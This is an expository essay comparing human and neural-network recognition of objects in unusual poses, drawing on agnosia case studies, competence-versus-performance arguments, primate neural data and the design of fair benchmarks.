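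In a later study, Warrington and Taylor (1978) asked patients to match different views of the same object, and to match objects that looked different but had the same use (revisited in Warrington, Davidoff and colleagues, 2009, *Warrington and Taylor's 1978 paper*). Damage to the right hemisphere impaired matching by view, while damage to the left impaired matching by use. These are differences between groups of patients, but they suggest that a person can have trouble with unusual views and still know what objects are for.

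*From Action to Cognition* credits Lissauer with distinguishing two stages of visual recognition: forming a conscious percept and connecting it to its meaning. He was the first to describe visual agnosia, a disorder in which people can't recognise objects by sight although their basic vision is adequate. Damage at either stage can prevent recognition, so failing to name a picture doesn't show which stage has failed.

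According to *Making Memories*, most people with agnosia have impaired memory for objects as well as impaired perception, but some retain stored representations of objects they can't recognise. Perception and memory may also affect each other over time. One patient, H.J.A., gradually became slightly worse at drawing objects from memory, perhaps because faulty perception no longer kept the memories accurate.

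A person who fails to recognise an object from an unusual view may lack knowledge of the object, or may be unable to retrieve it from that image. Doctors can tell which by testing the patient's knowledge in other ways, such as asking what the object is for or having the patient identify it by touch. An image classifier outputs only labels. If it has learned about buses only from photographs, it is less clear what its knowledge of buses would be, apart from its ability to label them.

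Researchers can still look for usable information inside a network. Michalkiewicz and colleagues did this for accidental viewpoints and found that CLIP's representations contained far more information about the objects than its labels reflected.

The comparison with patients fits vision-language models better. If a model can describe a bus's underside in writing but mislabels a picture of it, the model evidently has relevant knowledge but probably fails to connect the image to that knowledge. Wang, Cai and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model failed to use rotation information that its image encoder had kept.

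### Do people and networks take the same test?

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics to such failures. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. Infants' clumsiness, for example, hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they look longer at an object that floats without support.

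A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they can't form the sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

Firestone includes the overturned bus among the strange errors that have led people to doubt that machines resemble humans. He recommends making comparisons fairer by giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. For pose, the main differences to consider are time, labels and experience.

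Firestone suggests showing people images only briefly, so that they rely more on fast visual processing. When Ollikka and colleagues did this, people's accuracy fell to about the networks' level, so some of the gap may come from how much processing each can do. But people and networks made errors on different images, so the time limit didn't simply make people behave like networks.

A network that must choose from a fixed list of labels can't answer "some yellow vehicle on its side". Zhou and Firestone tested the effect of this limit with patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. When people had to choose from a few of the networks' labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. A fixed list can explain some bizarre answers, but not why a network labelled the school bus a snowplow, because "school bus" was on its list.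 Even when Ollikka and colleagues gave people and networks the same two options, a large gap between them remained.

People have handled toys, chairs and cups in many positions, while an ImageNet classifier has only its photographs. Firestone treats English speakers who have never learned Mandarin as lacking knowledge of it, not as being prevented from showing that knowledge. A classifier that fails because it never trained on overturned buses likewise lacks the relevant knowledge, even if more training would supply it, so by his reasoning its limited experience does not make the comparison with people unfair.

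Failures on rotated objects are fairly direct evidence about what a particular classifier has learned, but they don't show what networks of its kind could learn. Firestone describes networks that classified pictures by texture until researchers trained them to use shape, with pictures in which only shape was reliable. To find out what such networks could learn about pose, researchers have to control the training poses. Ibrahim and colleagues did this, as did Cooper and colleagues, and both groups found only partial transfer between objects.

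### Which differences remain after a fair comparison?

Firestone thinks some differences between people and networks remain after every reasonable adjustment. His example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on such problems, and all of them did little or no better than guessing. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Extra labels or blurrier vision would not have closed that gap.

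Even when people and networks differ in performance, the explanation for the difference can be wrong. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. They show that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks, contrary to earlier suggestions. Similarly, even if people need feedback to recognise overturned objects, a network might not.

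*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that some differences between networks and primates are growing. For years, networks that classified photographs more accurately also predicted the activity of neurons in the monkey visual system better. This trend continued until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. After that, more accurate networks predicted them less well.

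Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in another set of monkey recordings. About 30% of the networks they tested were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched the neurons' responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

The researchers also compared people and networks more directly, using an online game called ClickMe in which people marked the parts of a picture they considered most useful for recognising the object. They estimated which pixels most affected each network's decision and compared these with the parts people had marked. The best match came from a version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. More accurate networks matched people less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

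These results are a reason not to infer human-like vision from human-level accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about understanding, since a system could know what a bus is and still recognise it by features that people ignore. None of the three comparisons measures how accuracy changes when an object is turned over.

Training can reduce these differences. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the regions that people had marked, the networks made decisions more like people's and predicted the neurons' responses better. A useful next experiment would compare these networks with ordinary ones on objects in unusual poses.

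### Does success on rotated objects show understanding?

Neither failure nor success proves whether a classifier understands objects. Alcorn and colleagues' retrained AlexNet still failed on most poses of new objects, so testing it only on the bus it had trained on would have greatly overestimated how well it recognized buses.

Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtly different colours. The rats were actually smelling the paint on the maze walls, and the apparent skill disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

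This doubt applies less strongly to Gemini 1.5's high score, because the model may have trained on similar pictures. But having seen similar pictures doesn't by itself rule out understanding, since people also learn about objects by seeing them from many sides. If understanding required perfect recognition of every new object from every side, people would fail too, as they did with Bülthoff and Edelman's bent wires.

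In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of double standard "anthropofabulation", a bias in which researchers score machines or animals against an inflated idea of human ability. A fairer requirement is that classifiers transfer what they learn about some objects in unusual poses to other objects about as well as people do.

A model may also name a rotated object without being able to say how it is turned. Some people show the same pattern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails to understand the picture. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* describes a patient, Z., whom the ophthalmologist Friedrich Best reported on in 1917. Z. had extensive damage at the back of both hemispheres of his brain. He easily recognised upside-down objects but couldn't tell "n" from "u", say which way a hand was pointing, or tell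 whether a face was upright.

Some of the evidence about Z. is doubtful. Best apparently tested him with a portrait of the Kaiser, which he could have identified from other details. However, later researchers studied the condition more systematically and described other patients who could recognise objects in different orientations but not judge those orientations.

Naming an object and judging its orientation therefore seem to be partly separate abilities in people too. A model that names an overturned bus but can't report that it is overturned may still have the concept of a bus. But it would fall short of Marcus's "deep understanding", because it couldn't describe what had happened to the bus. It would also be of limited use in a self-driving car, which must predict whether the bus ahead is about to move.

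### What can a tester infer from a benchmark score?

A high score on a standard test is good evidence that a model will do well on more pictures from the same source, but not that it will do well on rare poses. Most objects in the test are upright, so rare poses barely affect the average. We also can't tell from the score which rule the model uses, as the stars and moons example shows.

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare how much different tests reveal. Let K be the hypothesis that a model's knowledge of a category carries over to poses it hasn't trained on. A test result changes the odds of K as follows:

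new odds = old odds × P(result if K is true) / P(result if K is false)

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. The last two columns give the number by which each result multiplies the odds.

| Test | Chance of passing if K is true | Chance of passing if K is false | Effect of passing | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95% | 95% | × 1 | × 1 |
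| Clear views, poses kept out of training | 90% | 20% | × 4.5 | × 0.125 |
| Clear views, poses included in training | 90% | 80% | × 1.1 | × 0.5 |
| Unclear views, poses kept out of training | 60% | 20% | × 3 | × 0.5 |

On these figures, testing on ordinary photographs provides no evidence about K, because a model passes equally often either way. Passing a test on rotated objects is strong evidence only if the model hasn't trained on those poses, and failing is strong evidence only if the pictures are clear enough that a model with the right knowledge would usually pass.

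A tester can check whether a picture is clear enough to recognize by showing it to people with the same choice of labels. It is harder to check whether a model saw similar poses in training, especially when a company doesn't publish its training data. The best solution is to control which poses of each category appear in the training data, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. For a commercial model, a tester could make new 3D objects, which at least rules out training on those particular objects.

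*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work on two further problems that affect the choice of test. One is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The other is that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's ability. For example, a model might recognise a bus but misread the instructions or answer in the wrong format. Testers can check for this by asking the same question in several ways and including upright objects as a control.

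Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined correct solution, and be difficult for most current models. The last condition helps researchers find weaknesses, but it also favours tests on which models do badly. To estimate how well a model handles unusual poses in general, a tester should choose the poses before seeing any model's results, and report results for both easy and hard poses.
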